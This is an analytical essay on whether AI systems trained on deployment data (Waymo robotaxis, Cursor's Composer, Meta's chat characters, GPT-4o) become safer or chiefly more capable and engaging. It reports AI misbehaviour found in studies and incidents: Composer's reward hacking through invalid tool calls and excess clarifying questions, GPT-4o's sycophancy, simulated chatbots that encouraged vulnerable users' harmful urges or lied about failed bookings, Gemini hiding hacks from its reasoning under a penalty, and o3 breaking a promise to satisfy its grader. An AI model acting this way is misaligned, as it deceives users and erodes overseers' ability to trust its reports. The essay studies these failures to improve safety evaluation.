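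Empty cars are another difficulty, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody on board to hurt. In the insurers' study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Among the crashes Jang compared, somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only the driverless cars with people inside raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. This is a strong reply because it suggests that the cars have fewer violent crashes, not just fewer people to injure.

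Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that lower total risk is not enough, because it can hide a transfer of risk to another group or driving that would count as negligent in a person. Early figures did not rule out a transfer of risk to cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate with cyclists 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below to 269% above. Waymo's larger record is more reassuring, with nine injury crashes involving cyclists when 65 were expected. Those totals cannot show whether a car was negligent, because that depends on how it drove in a particular crash.

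### RAND's case for early release

If robotaxis improve through use, holding them back until they are excellent may lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, makes this argument with a model of US road deaths. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the assumptions the user must supply: how much people will travel, how quickly human driving will become safer, when automated cars will arrive and how fast they will spread, how much extra travel they will cause, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model calculates deaths with and without automated cars from these assumptions, which it does not predict itself.

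RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035. They account for 80% of US miles after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040, reach 80% of miles in 30 years and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

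Kalra and Groves compared releasing autonomous vehicles when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across 500 such futures. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future and over the short term in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

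The benefit depends heavily on how much the cars improve after release. Cars that drive 80% of all miles prevent 72% of deaths if they are 90% safer, but only 8% if they are 10% safer. If the early cars never improved, each mile they drove after 2035 would save about a ninth as many lives as in RAND's scenario. Since they drive most of their miles after that date, the total lives saved would drop from 1.1 million to somewhat over 120,000, well below the 580,000 saved by waiting.

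Even if improvement stalled, waiting would not necessarily be the better policy. If cars cannot become nearly perfect without wide use, the better cars of 2040 would never arrive, and saving 120,000 lives would still be a gain. If laboratories can produce those better cars anyway, they could replace the early ones in 2040. Early release does worse than waiting only if it blocks something better or causes harm itself. For instance, owners might keep cars that they cannot upgrade. Cars that are only 10% safer would also increase deaths if they led their owners to drive more than 11% farther.

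Kalra also warns that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. Something like this happened to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, though other robotaxi companies carried on. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian beneath a Cruise car, which then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts that regulators concluded Cruise had been less than truthful about the event, and that General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

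RAND's early scenario assumes a car that is already safer than human drivers, but Kalra conceded in 2017 that there was no accepted way to establish this before wide use. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless car project, but said that neither the spouse nor the companies influenced the report. Waymo now cites the study when people ask why it does not wait for perfect technology. *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* rejects this kind of reasoning. It argues that a company should first reach a level of safety acceptable to the people affected, and that "we're always improving!" is no answer to persistent failures.

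### Does learning explain the record?

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars crash less than people do, but much weaker evidence that learning from incidents is the reason. Waymo has other advantages, all of which a company could have before learning from any crash on the road. It also credits its combination of cameras, lidar and radar, its detailed maps, its simulator and the separate software that checks each planned path. Its cars have no driver who might drink or text, they keep to the speed limit, and they work in cities with little snow.

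Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco at about the same time as Waymo, and the 2024 study of the city found that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile. Cruise had driven fewer than a million driverless miles, so it had less experience to learn from, but its cars also differed in design and in the streets and hours they drove. Having a fleet and its records was not enough to produce Waymo's results.

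If learning were steadily making Waymo's cars safer, their advantage over human drivers should have grown. For injury crashes it has hardly changed, going from an 80% reduction in the peer-reviewed paper on the first 7.1 million miles to 82% now. The raw rate appears to have risen from 0.41 injury crashes per million miles in an early version of that paper (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) to 0.67 today, but the earlier figure represents only about three crashes and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.09 to 1.23. *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) gives the reduction in serious injuries as 85% at 56.7 million miles. It has since grown to 95%, but this increase also rests on a handful of crashes.

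A constant advantage could still reflect learning, because Waymo moved into new cities, airports and denser streets over these years, and its software may have had to improve to keep the same lead. Separating the record by software version would help to show whether it did, but Waymo has mostly not done so, arguing that smaller groups of miles give less certain results. With roughly 180 injury crashes now on record, comparing at least the larger periods looks feasible.

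The best public evidence comes from looking at each city separately, which removes the effect of adding new cities. The insurers' study allows this for Phoenix and San Francisco, but Waymo drove too little in either city before 2023 for the earlier rates to be reliable.

| City and year | Driverless miles, millions | Reportable crashes | Per million miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
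| Phoenix, 2023 | 6.52 | 10 | 1.53 | 4 | 0.61 |
| Phoenix, 2024 | 20.9 | 20 | 0.96 | 3 | 0.14 |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 2.46 | 6 | 2.44 | 2 | 0.81 |
| San Francisco, 2024 | 13.5 | 19 | 1.41 | 3 | 0.22 |

Both rates fell in both cities. If each city's crash rate had stayed the same, about 11 of the 55 crashes would have happened in 2023, but 16 did. Chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in fifteen. Similarly, two or three of the twelve injury crashes would have happened in 2023, but six did, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in fifty. So the cars probably became safer within these cities, although the numbers are small and the researchers had to judge which crashes to count.

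Broader data point weakly in the same direction. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided reported incidents by the miles that all companies drove in California from 2020 to 2024. The rate drifted down, but chance could easily explain the decline, and some of the incidents happened outside California.

Even a definite fall within one city would not show what caused it. Between 2023 and 2024, Waymo could have improved its maps, trained more in simulation or sent its cars down quieter streets. A more direct test would compare how often one kind of failure, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, occurred per opportunity before and after the repair.

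## The view that fleet learning chiefly adds capability and reach

Even if Waymo's cars did become safer by learning from their incidents, the method isn't specific to safety, because training raises whatever score the operator chooses. The 96 robots got better at packing phones because their operators scored them on that. Scoring a system on collisions will probably reduce collisions, but if the operator scores it on how often people come back, more users will return and any gain in safety will be a side effect.

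A better product also attracts more users, who leave more records, which the operator uses to improve the product again. Companies call this a flywheel. It gives the system more users and more capabilities, whether or not the system has become less dangerous. Even a careful operator could fix every failure that its score captures and still spread the failures that the score misses. If this view is right, fleets should show clear gains on whatever the operator rewards and no reliable gain on harms that nobody scores.

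### How driving improves with data

Waymo's researchers have measured how much a driving model gains from more data and computing. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on up to 5.6 million miles of driving. Each model received five seconds of a traffic scene and predicted how eight road users, including the Waymo car, would move over the next 11 seconds. The team scored the predictions by their logarithmic loss, where lower is better. As the amount of computing C used in training grew, the loss of the best model followed the curve

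L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞,

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computing cannot lower.

Staying on this curve requires more data as well as more computing. The best dataset size grew roughly as C^0.44 and the best model size as C^0.63, where C is the amount of computing, so ten times the computing requires about 2.8 times the data and a model 4.3 times as large. For the same computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many miles of data to learn the rarer manoeuvres. If so, the company with the most cars on the road would have an advantage.

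A fleet can also learn from the traffic it passes. When the team left the Waymo car's own movements out of training, the models still learned to predict that car's movements from those of other traffic. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of a person driving the car. This may overstate the value of observed miles, because Waymo's own cars recorded all the traffic in the study.

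Better prediction also improved driving in simulation, where the number of failed runs fell as training increased. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had, so creeping through a junction also counted as a failure. The published curve combines these outcomes, so it shows that the car drove more like a person but not how much of the gain was in safety.

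The study is better evidence for the value of data in general than for fleet learning. It used only miles driven by safety drivers and excluded those driven by the software. Waymo's driverless cars now cover 5.6 million miles in about ten days, but those miles contain the software's habits as well as its mistakes, and the study does not show how valuable they are. The curve also flattened towards its floor, perhaps because the dataset was too small or described each scene too crudely.

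### A coding agent that trains on its users

Cursor, which makes programming tools, has an agent called Composer that reads a customer's code, runs commands and makes edits. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that simulated practice works well for coding because engineers can closely copy a programmer's computer. The programmer is much harder to simulate, because they change their mind, give vague instructions and notice only some mistakes. Cursor therefore applies reinforcement learning to real sessions as customers work.

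Each cycle begins with software in the customer's editor that records reactions, such as whether an edit stayed in the code. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from use of the current version, converts the reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests that nothing has become significantly worse and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers may work with several versions of the agent in one day. Cursor keeps the cycle short because the rewards are noisy and most informative about the version that produced them. Training on reactions to an older version makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

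Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are all gains in usefulness. Users can keep an edit for months without noticing a security flaw in it, so they would have no reason to complain.

Live training also produced two cases of reward hacking. In one, the problem arose from tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for instance to open a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose a success scored 1 point, a failure scored −1, and Composer had a 30% chance of succeeding at a task. An honest attempt would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. An invalid call would score zero, so it would be the better choice on any task where the chance of success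 was below 50%. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because part of its reward came from its edits and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Programmers want an agent to ask when instructions are ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never stopped being advantageous, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward. Users usually keep a larger share of an agent's edits when it makes only the easy ones, so this hack could have improved the first figure in Cursor's A/B test while making the product worse.

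Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores its data. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted hack "becomes a bug report". Real use has another advantage over simulation. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two.

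The reply is convincing for hacks that frustrate users, as both of these did. But Cursor caught the clarifying questions by watching the editing rate, and it does not say whether any customer had complained. The reply also holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. It does not cover cases where users like the result of the hack or where the hack harms somebody else.

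It is uncertain how much of Composer's capability comes from live use. Cursor's *Composer* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, against 52.2% for Composer 2. But Cursor's *Composer 2.5* says that training used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and that increase may explain more of the gain than live use does.

The growth in reach is easier to see. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had finished buying it, which gave Cursor access to far more computing power. The two companies are training a much larger model from scratch on their combined data. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product itself became Grok Build in November. Whatever Cursor learned from programmers may therefore end up in a system with more uses than editing code.

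### Engagement as the goal

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually full account of a flywheel whose stated goal was to increase engagement rather than to get a task right. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta measured the breadth of engagement as the average share of days in a week on which users engaged with the characters, and its depth as the average amount of use among people who engaged at all.

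After each release, Meta sampled conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and had paid annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they were. Meta trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the chat model to favour replies that the reward model scored highly. It released eight versions to the public between August 2024 and April 2025 and ran a seven-day A/B test on each. Seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

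Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one model, one using conversation openings from the latest version's users and the other using openings from users of earlier versions. The copy trained on the latest conversations achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is better evidence for the flywheel than Waymo's scaling study because it isolates the value of records from the current system.

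The model got worse at some skills that Meta was not rewarding. The Llama model that Meta started from scored 68.0% on a test of difficult mathematics and 86.0% on a set of short programming problems. The seventh version, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% and 66.6%. Meta did not need its characters to be good at mathematics, so this decline was probably acceptable. But it shows that a model can get better at what its operator wants while getting worse at other things, and a safety behaviour that nobody measured could decline in the same way.

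Version 12 was the exception among the eight releases. The reward model rated its responses above the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The chat model had learned to produce responses that scored well but that people did not like more. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This protects engagement from a faulty score, but it doesn't address the risk that a score succeeds in raising engagement while rewarding the wrong thing.

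Nie and colleagues also tried to learn directly from what users did, and found these signals too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. People often give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when the character is thanking or complimenting them, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to flatter. They also tend to give it after a final answer rather than a clarifying question, which teaches the model to ask too few questions, whereas Composer had learned to ask too many. Meta kept two of the signals, the thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, but only to help select training examples.

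Meta built safety checks into the process. Software screens characters when people create them, blocks unsafe prompts and replies during conversations, and filters the records before training. A new version has to pass automated tests and a red-team review, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But the twelve measures that Nie and colleagues chart across all 15 versions cover refusals, tone, format and instruction-following, and none is a rate of harmful replies. Wrongful refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%, preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%, and positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Most users would welcome these changes, but a model that was becoming too agreeable would produce similar figures.

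A seven-day test is also too short to reveal dependence on a chatbot. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use does harm, since lonely or unwell people may use chatbots more, but it is a reason for operators to hesitate before counting deeper engagement as a benefit to the user.

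### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when user approval has too much influence on training. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

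The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new reward, together with changes to memory and other features, had weakened the main reward that was limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries put more of the blame on the weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

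OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might do, not on flattery of ordinary users. In the A/B test, people preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. This test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users liked the replies.

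Staff who try out each model by hand reported that this one felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone discussed its sycophancy before the release. OpenAI chose to rely on the figures over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users complained as soon as the update was public. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Supporters of fleet learning can fairly point out that real use revealed in two days what the tests had missed. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over it even when the A/B results are good.

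The rollback was only partial. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This is strong evidence for the view that fleet learning chiefly adds capability, because it shows that an operator that trains everything into one model cannot easily remove a harmful trait without also losing useful skills.

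Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases extend well beyond the four days of the April update, and a journalist's count cannot establish how many would have happened anyway. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less and responded better to signs of distress, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with people, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were still protesting when OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's final retirement for 13 February 2026, although only 0.1% of users used it each day.

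### A warning from simulated users

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had described a more troubling version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, received ratings and trained on them.

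In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a wish to return to drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the urge. The chatbot learned to identify these susceptible users by how they described themselves. It encouraged their urges while still giving most people sound advice, even when the susceptible users made up only 2% of the total.

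In another setting, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and gave bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Such a user would eventually discover the truth, but the thumbs-up would already be in the training data. Cursor's reply about real users fails in both settings because nobody complains at the time.

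Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of it. Using a separate model to filter out harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, and it stopped the booking chatbot from lying about its success. But the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to flag.

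When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained therapy model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the tests did not reveal the damage. An average over all users would also have changed little. If a chatbot gave harmful advice to every susceptible user and good advice to everyone else, 98% of its users would have no harmful advice to report. With 500 million weekly users, the other 2% would be ten million people.

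The experiment tested only small models that are now old, involved no real people, and used susceptible users whom the researchers wrote to reward bad advice. It shows that this kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit a susceptible minority if one exists, but not how large that minority is among real users. The GPT-4o update, by contrast, flattered people generally, which is probably why the complaints came so quickly. A model that flattered only the most suggestible users might have stayed in service much longer.

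### Who trains on conversations, and on what terms

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six large developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Some let people opt out and others do not, according to Stanford University (2025).

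Anthropic was the last of the major providers to adopt this default, in September 2025, as IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* notes. Users of its chatbot, Claude, can opt out. If they do not, the company keeps their conversations for five years instead of 30 days, according to University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026). Business customers usually have stronger protection in their contracts, so developers may learn more from consumers than from companies using the same models.

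These terms affect how quickly developers can use deployment data to improve their models, because few people change a default setting. They do less to protect people from the results, since someone who opts out keeps their own conversations out of training but still talks to a model shaped by other people's approval. Opting out may also withhold evidence of danger, because developers can use past conversations to forecast how a new model will fail.

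Consent can also become outdated when a company is sold. While SpaceX was buying Cursor in the summer of 2026, Cursor's engineers found a potential problem with a new product they were building for SpaceX, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. A programmer who agreed to help improve a code editor might not have agreed to help train SpaceX's general-purpose AI.

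### When capability is safety

Supporters of fleet learning reply that capability and safety are often the same thing. A car that detects pedestrians sooner is more capable, and it will hit fewer of them. A coding agent that understands a program better is less likely to break it. Supporters therefore see little sense in complaining that fleet learning adds capability, because a lack of capability causes many of the failures, as it did at the left turn in Munich.

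This is a good reply when the operator's score includes the harm and the operator keeps the improvement as a margin of safety. Suppose a car needs half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. If it detects pedestrians at 40 metres, it can stop in time from about 43 miles per hour. Software that detects them at 60 metres would let it stop from that speed with 20 metres to spare. But the operator could instead let the car drive at 54 miles per hour, and it would then need the full 60 metres to stop. The car would be more capable but no safer, and any collision at full speed would involve about 60% more energy. Operators have a reason to use up the margin, since passengers want to arrive sooner, and Waymo's researchers counted too little progress as a failure.

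The reply is weaker when the danger comes from what a user wants. A coding agent that gets better at finding flaws in software will help a programmer repair them and a criminal exploit them. Both users may keep the agent's code and send no dissatisfied follow-up, so a reward like Cursor's would be equally high for both sessions.

It fails altogether when the harm depends on the new skill. The therapy chatbot could exploit 2% of its users only because it had learned to recognise them. If it had been unable to tell users apart, training would probably have taught it to give everyone sound advice, because 98% of users rewarded that.

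## The view that some of the record must be kept out of training

Nobody had designed the standard tests to catch what the therapy chatbot was doing to its susceptible users. Training can also make a test that used to work unreliable. If an operator trains its system to score well on a measure of danger, a better score may mean that the system fails less often, or only that its failures no longer show up in the score, and the operator cannot tell which from the score alone. On this view, the operator should train on most of its record and keep the rest only for measurement.

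### One hundred logged failures

Suppose a robotaxi operator has logged 100 failures and can replay each one in simulation. Engineers set aside 20 at random and train a new version of the software on the other 80. The new version handles 78 of the 80 training cases correctly (98%), but only 9 of the 20 held-out cases (45%). The held-out rate is the better forecast of how the software will handle the next case of the same kind, because it has not trained on that one either.

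Twenty cases allow only a rough estimate of the true repair rate. With 9 passes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 68%. That rules out a rate of 98%, but 20 cases are too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 95%.

When engineers divide the record, they should also keep failures from one place together. If five failures happened at one junction and four of them go into training, the fifth is hardly a new test. Engineers should also replay the held-out cases on the old version, because some failures depend on chance. If the old software now passes four of the 20, the training accounts for only about five of the nine passes. Engineers also need a held-out sample of ordinary driving to find new faults in scenes that used to go well, since the old version failed every case in the current set.

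Holding out cases does not help if the scoring itself is wrong. Suppose the operator counts any left turn without hard braking as a success. Training might teach the car to keep rolling towards an oncoming car instead of braking, and the score would rise on both the training turns and the held-out ones. To detect this, the operator would need a second measure not used in training, such as how close the two cars came.

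*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a numerical example to compare training on a test with saving it for the end. Suppose 10% of the many available training methods produce an aligned AI system, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it would pass 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If developers use the test only at the end and discard every system that fails, the one they keep has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train each system to pass, and the test is easy to get around, nearly all 1,000 will pass and the chance drops to about 10%. The 50% figure follows from the arithmetic, but the drop to 10% is a judgement about how training would behave, as the post concedes.

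### How a test wears out

A test can lose its value even if the operator never trains on it. Suppose the engineers build 20 versions of the software, each of which repairs half of the faults, and release whichever does best on the 20 held-out failures. Each version should pass about ten, but some will pass more by chance. If the versions' results are independent, the best will pass about 14 on average. The operator would then report a repair rate of about 70% for software that repairs 50%.

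A larger test set stays reliable through more uses. With 2,000 held-out failures, the best of the 20 versions would score only about 52%. Frequent releases make a test unreliable sooner, and a company that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor can, could consult the same test more than 1,700 times in a year. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* accepts that developers can overfit to a test this way, but says that in practice this is much less of a problem than training on the test directly. That is less reassuring for an operator that makes thousands of releases a year than for one that makes a few.

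The remedy is to keep adding new cases. An operator can move each held-out failure into the training set after a few releases and replace it with a recent one, so no failure stays out of training for good. New cases also help when the system has changed. When OpenAI's model for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, then used the lessons both to improve the model's alignment and to write new tests. If the same incidents guided both, the new tests had already lost some of their value as an independent check, and it would have been safer to reserve some incidents for testing.

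### Waymo's Driver and its Critic

Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic share a foundation model, and the blind spots they could have in common depend on what they take from it. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data. Another, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. The model also produces a compact description of each scene, listing objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses this description to validate the Driver's plans, run simulations and provide feedback for the Critic.

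An object missing from the description could therefore be missing everywhere. If the model failed to recognise a person lying in the road, the Driver might carry on, the Simulator might rebuild the scene without the person, and the Critic might rate the drive as faultless. Prediction errors could spread the same way. If the model underestimates how fast cars emerge from behind a stopped bus, the simulated cars will emerge too slowly, and the Driver will pass a test that is too easy.

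Nobody has shown that Waymo's system has these faults, and the Critic has some advantages over the Driver. Waymo adapts the Critic to a different task, and it does not have to react in a fraction of a second. It also works from logs, which contain what happened next. By the time the Critic analyses a left turn, the hidden car has come into view, and the log records the jolt of a collision even if the model did not recognise what the vehicle hit.

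Even a modest overlap in blind spots would matter. Suppose the Driver makes an error in one scene in 10,000 and the Critic misses 1% of errors. If the two fail independently, one scene in a million contains an error that the Critic misses. If a tenth of the Driver's errors come from a blind spot that the Critic always shares, about one scene in 92,000 does, which is about eleven times as many.

The onboard validation layer offers a different kind of protection by checking paths against physical limits. It could block a turn that was too tight for the car's speed even if the Driver and the Critic both rated it highly. Waymo calls this layer independent, but it also lists signals for validating paths among the foundation model's outputs, so the independence is probably incomplete. A rule about keeping clear of pedestrians cannot protect someone missing from the layer's data, and Waymo does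 not say whether the layer detects objects itself.

Human review adds evidence from outside the model. Riders and residents can report problems that the Critic missed, and experts use their own judgement in release decisions. However, the Critic is meant partly to let engineers concentrate on the most complex cases, so they may mostly see kinds of trouble that it already detects. Reviewers could check directly for missed faults by examining a random sample of clips from drives the Critic passed. If they examined 3,000 clips and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one such clip in 1,000 contained a fault they would recognise.

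### A penalty that hid the evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which can leave evidence that cars do not. When a model plans to cheat on a task, the plan often appears in that reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during training.

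The run was small and contributed to no production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while the features of solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

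Anyone monitoring the reasoning for those terms would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though one small run cannot establish how large the effect would be in other models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so OpenAI's models might have hidden less.

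Dragan and Popa give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy holds out a whole type of record, not a share of the cases. Google can still read the reasoning for signs of hacking and penalise a hack that shows in the finished work, but it gives up the chance to train directly against a bad plan that appears only in the reasoning.

### Models that follow the grader

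Held-out cases are also less useful if a system can work out what its evaluator wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

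A model that tries to satisfy its grader (the automated process that scores its work) normally behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers intend, because the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Any difference in behaviour between the copies showed how far the model followed the grader's preferences over the leadership's. The team used training documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test.

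In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing some coding work. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
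| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The team also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the versions sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The saved versions had no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that the public used.

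The late version broke its promise only 9% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding honesty. An operator that tested it under those conditions would have found a fairly honest model and learned little about how it would behave under a different grader. Testing it on new cases would not solve this, because the model would apply the same knowledge of the grader to them. More varied training might not help either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns as much reward as one that shares its developers' aims, so training cannot penalise the difference. An operator would therefore need some evidence from situations where the model has no sign of a grader, such as ordinary work that a person checks weeks later.

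### NASA's custody of pilots' reports

An operator that keeps some of its own records out of training can always change its mind, especially if a release is late and the withheld failures look useful. It could avoid the temptation by giving those records to an outside body. NASA has held sensitive safety reports for American aviation for 50 years, through its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

The system followed an airline crash in 1974. The investigation revealed that people in the air traffic system were not sharing information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports* by AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, proposed that NASA take on the work. Unlike the FAA, NASA cannot punish pilots for the mistakes they report. It began collecting reports on 15 April 1976, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod.

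Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can file reports. NASA's analysts remove anything that identifies the reporter and share the results with the industry. The FAA provides funding, but NASA pays for the system's director, to protect the system's independence (NASA, 2017). An advisory committee includes representatives of both agencies and of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

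Reporters also get legal protection. The FAA's *Business Rules* state that the agency may not use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the system excludes and passes to the authorities. If the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it may still waive the penalty if the pilot filed a report within ten days and has no violation on record from the previous five years, among other conditions listed in CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that the system had received a million reports in 36 years without once breaching confidentiality. She credited the reports with prompting the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential crew activity during critical parts of a flight.

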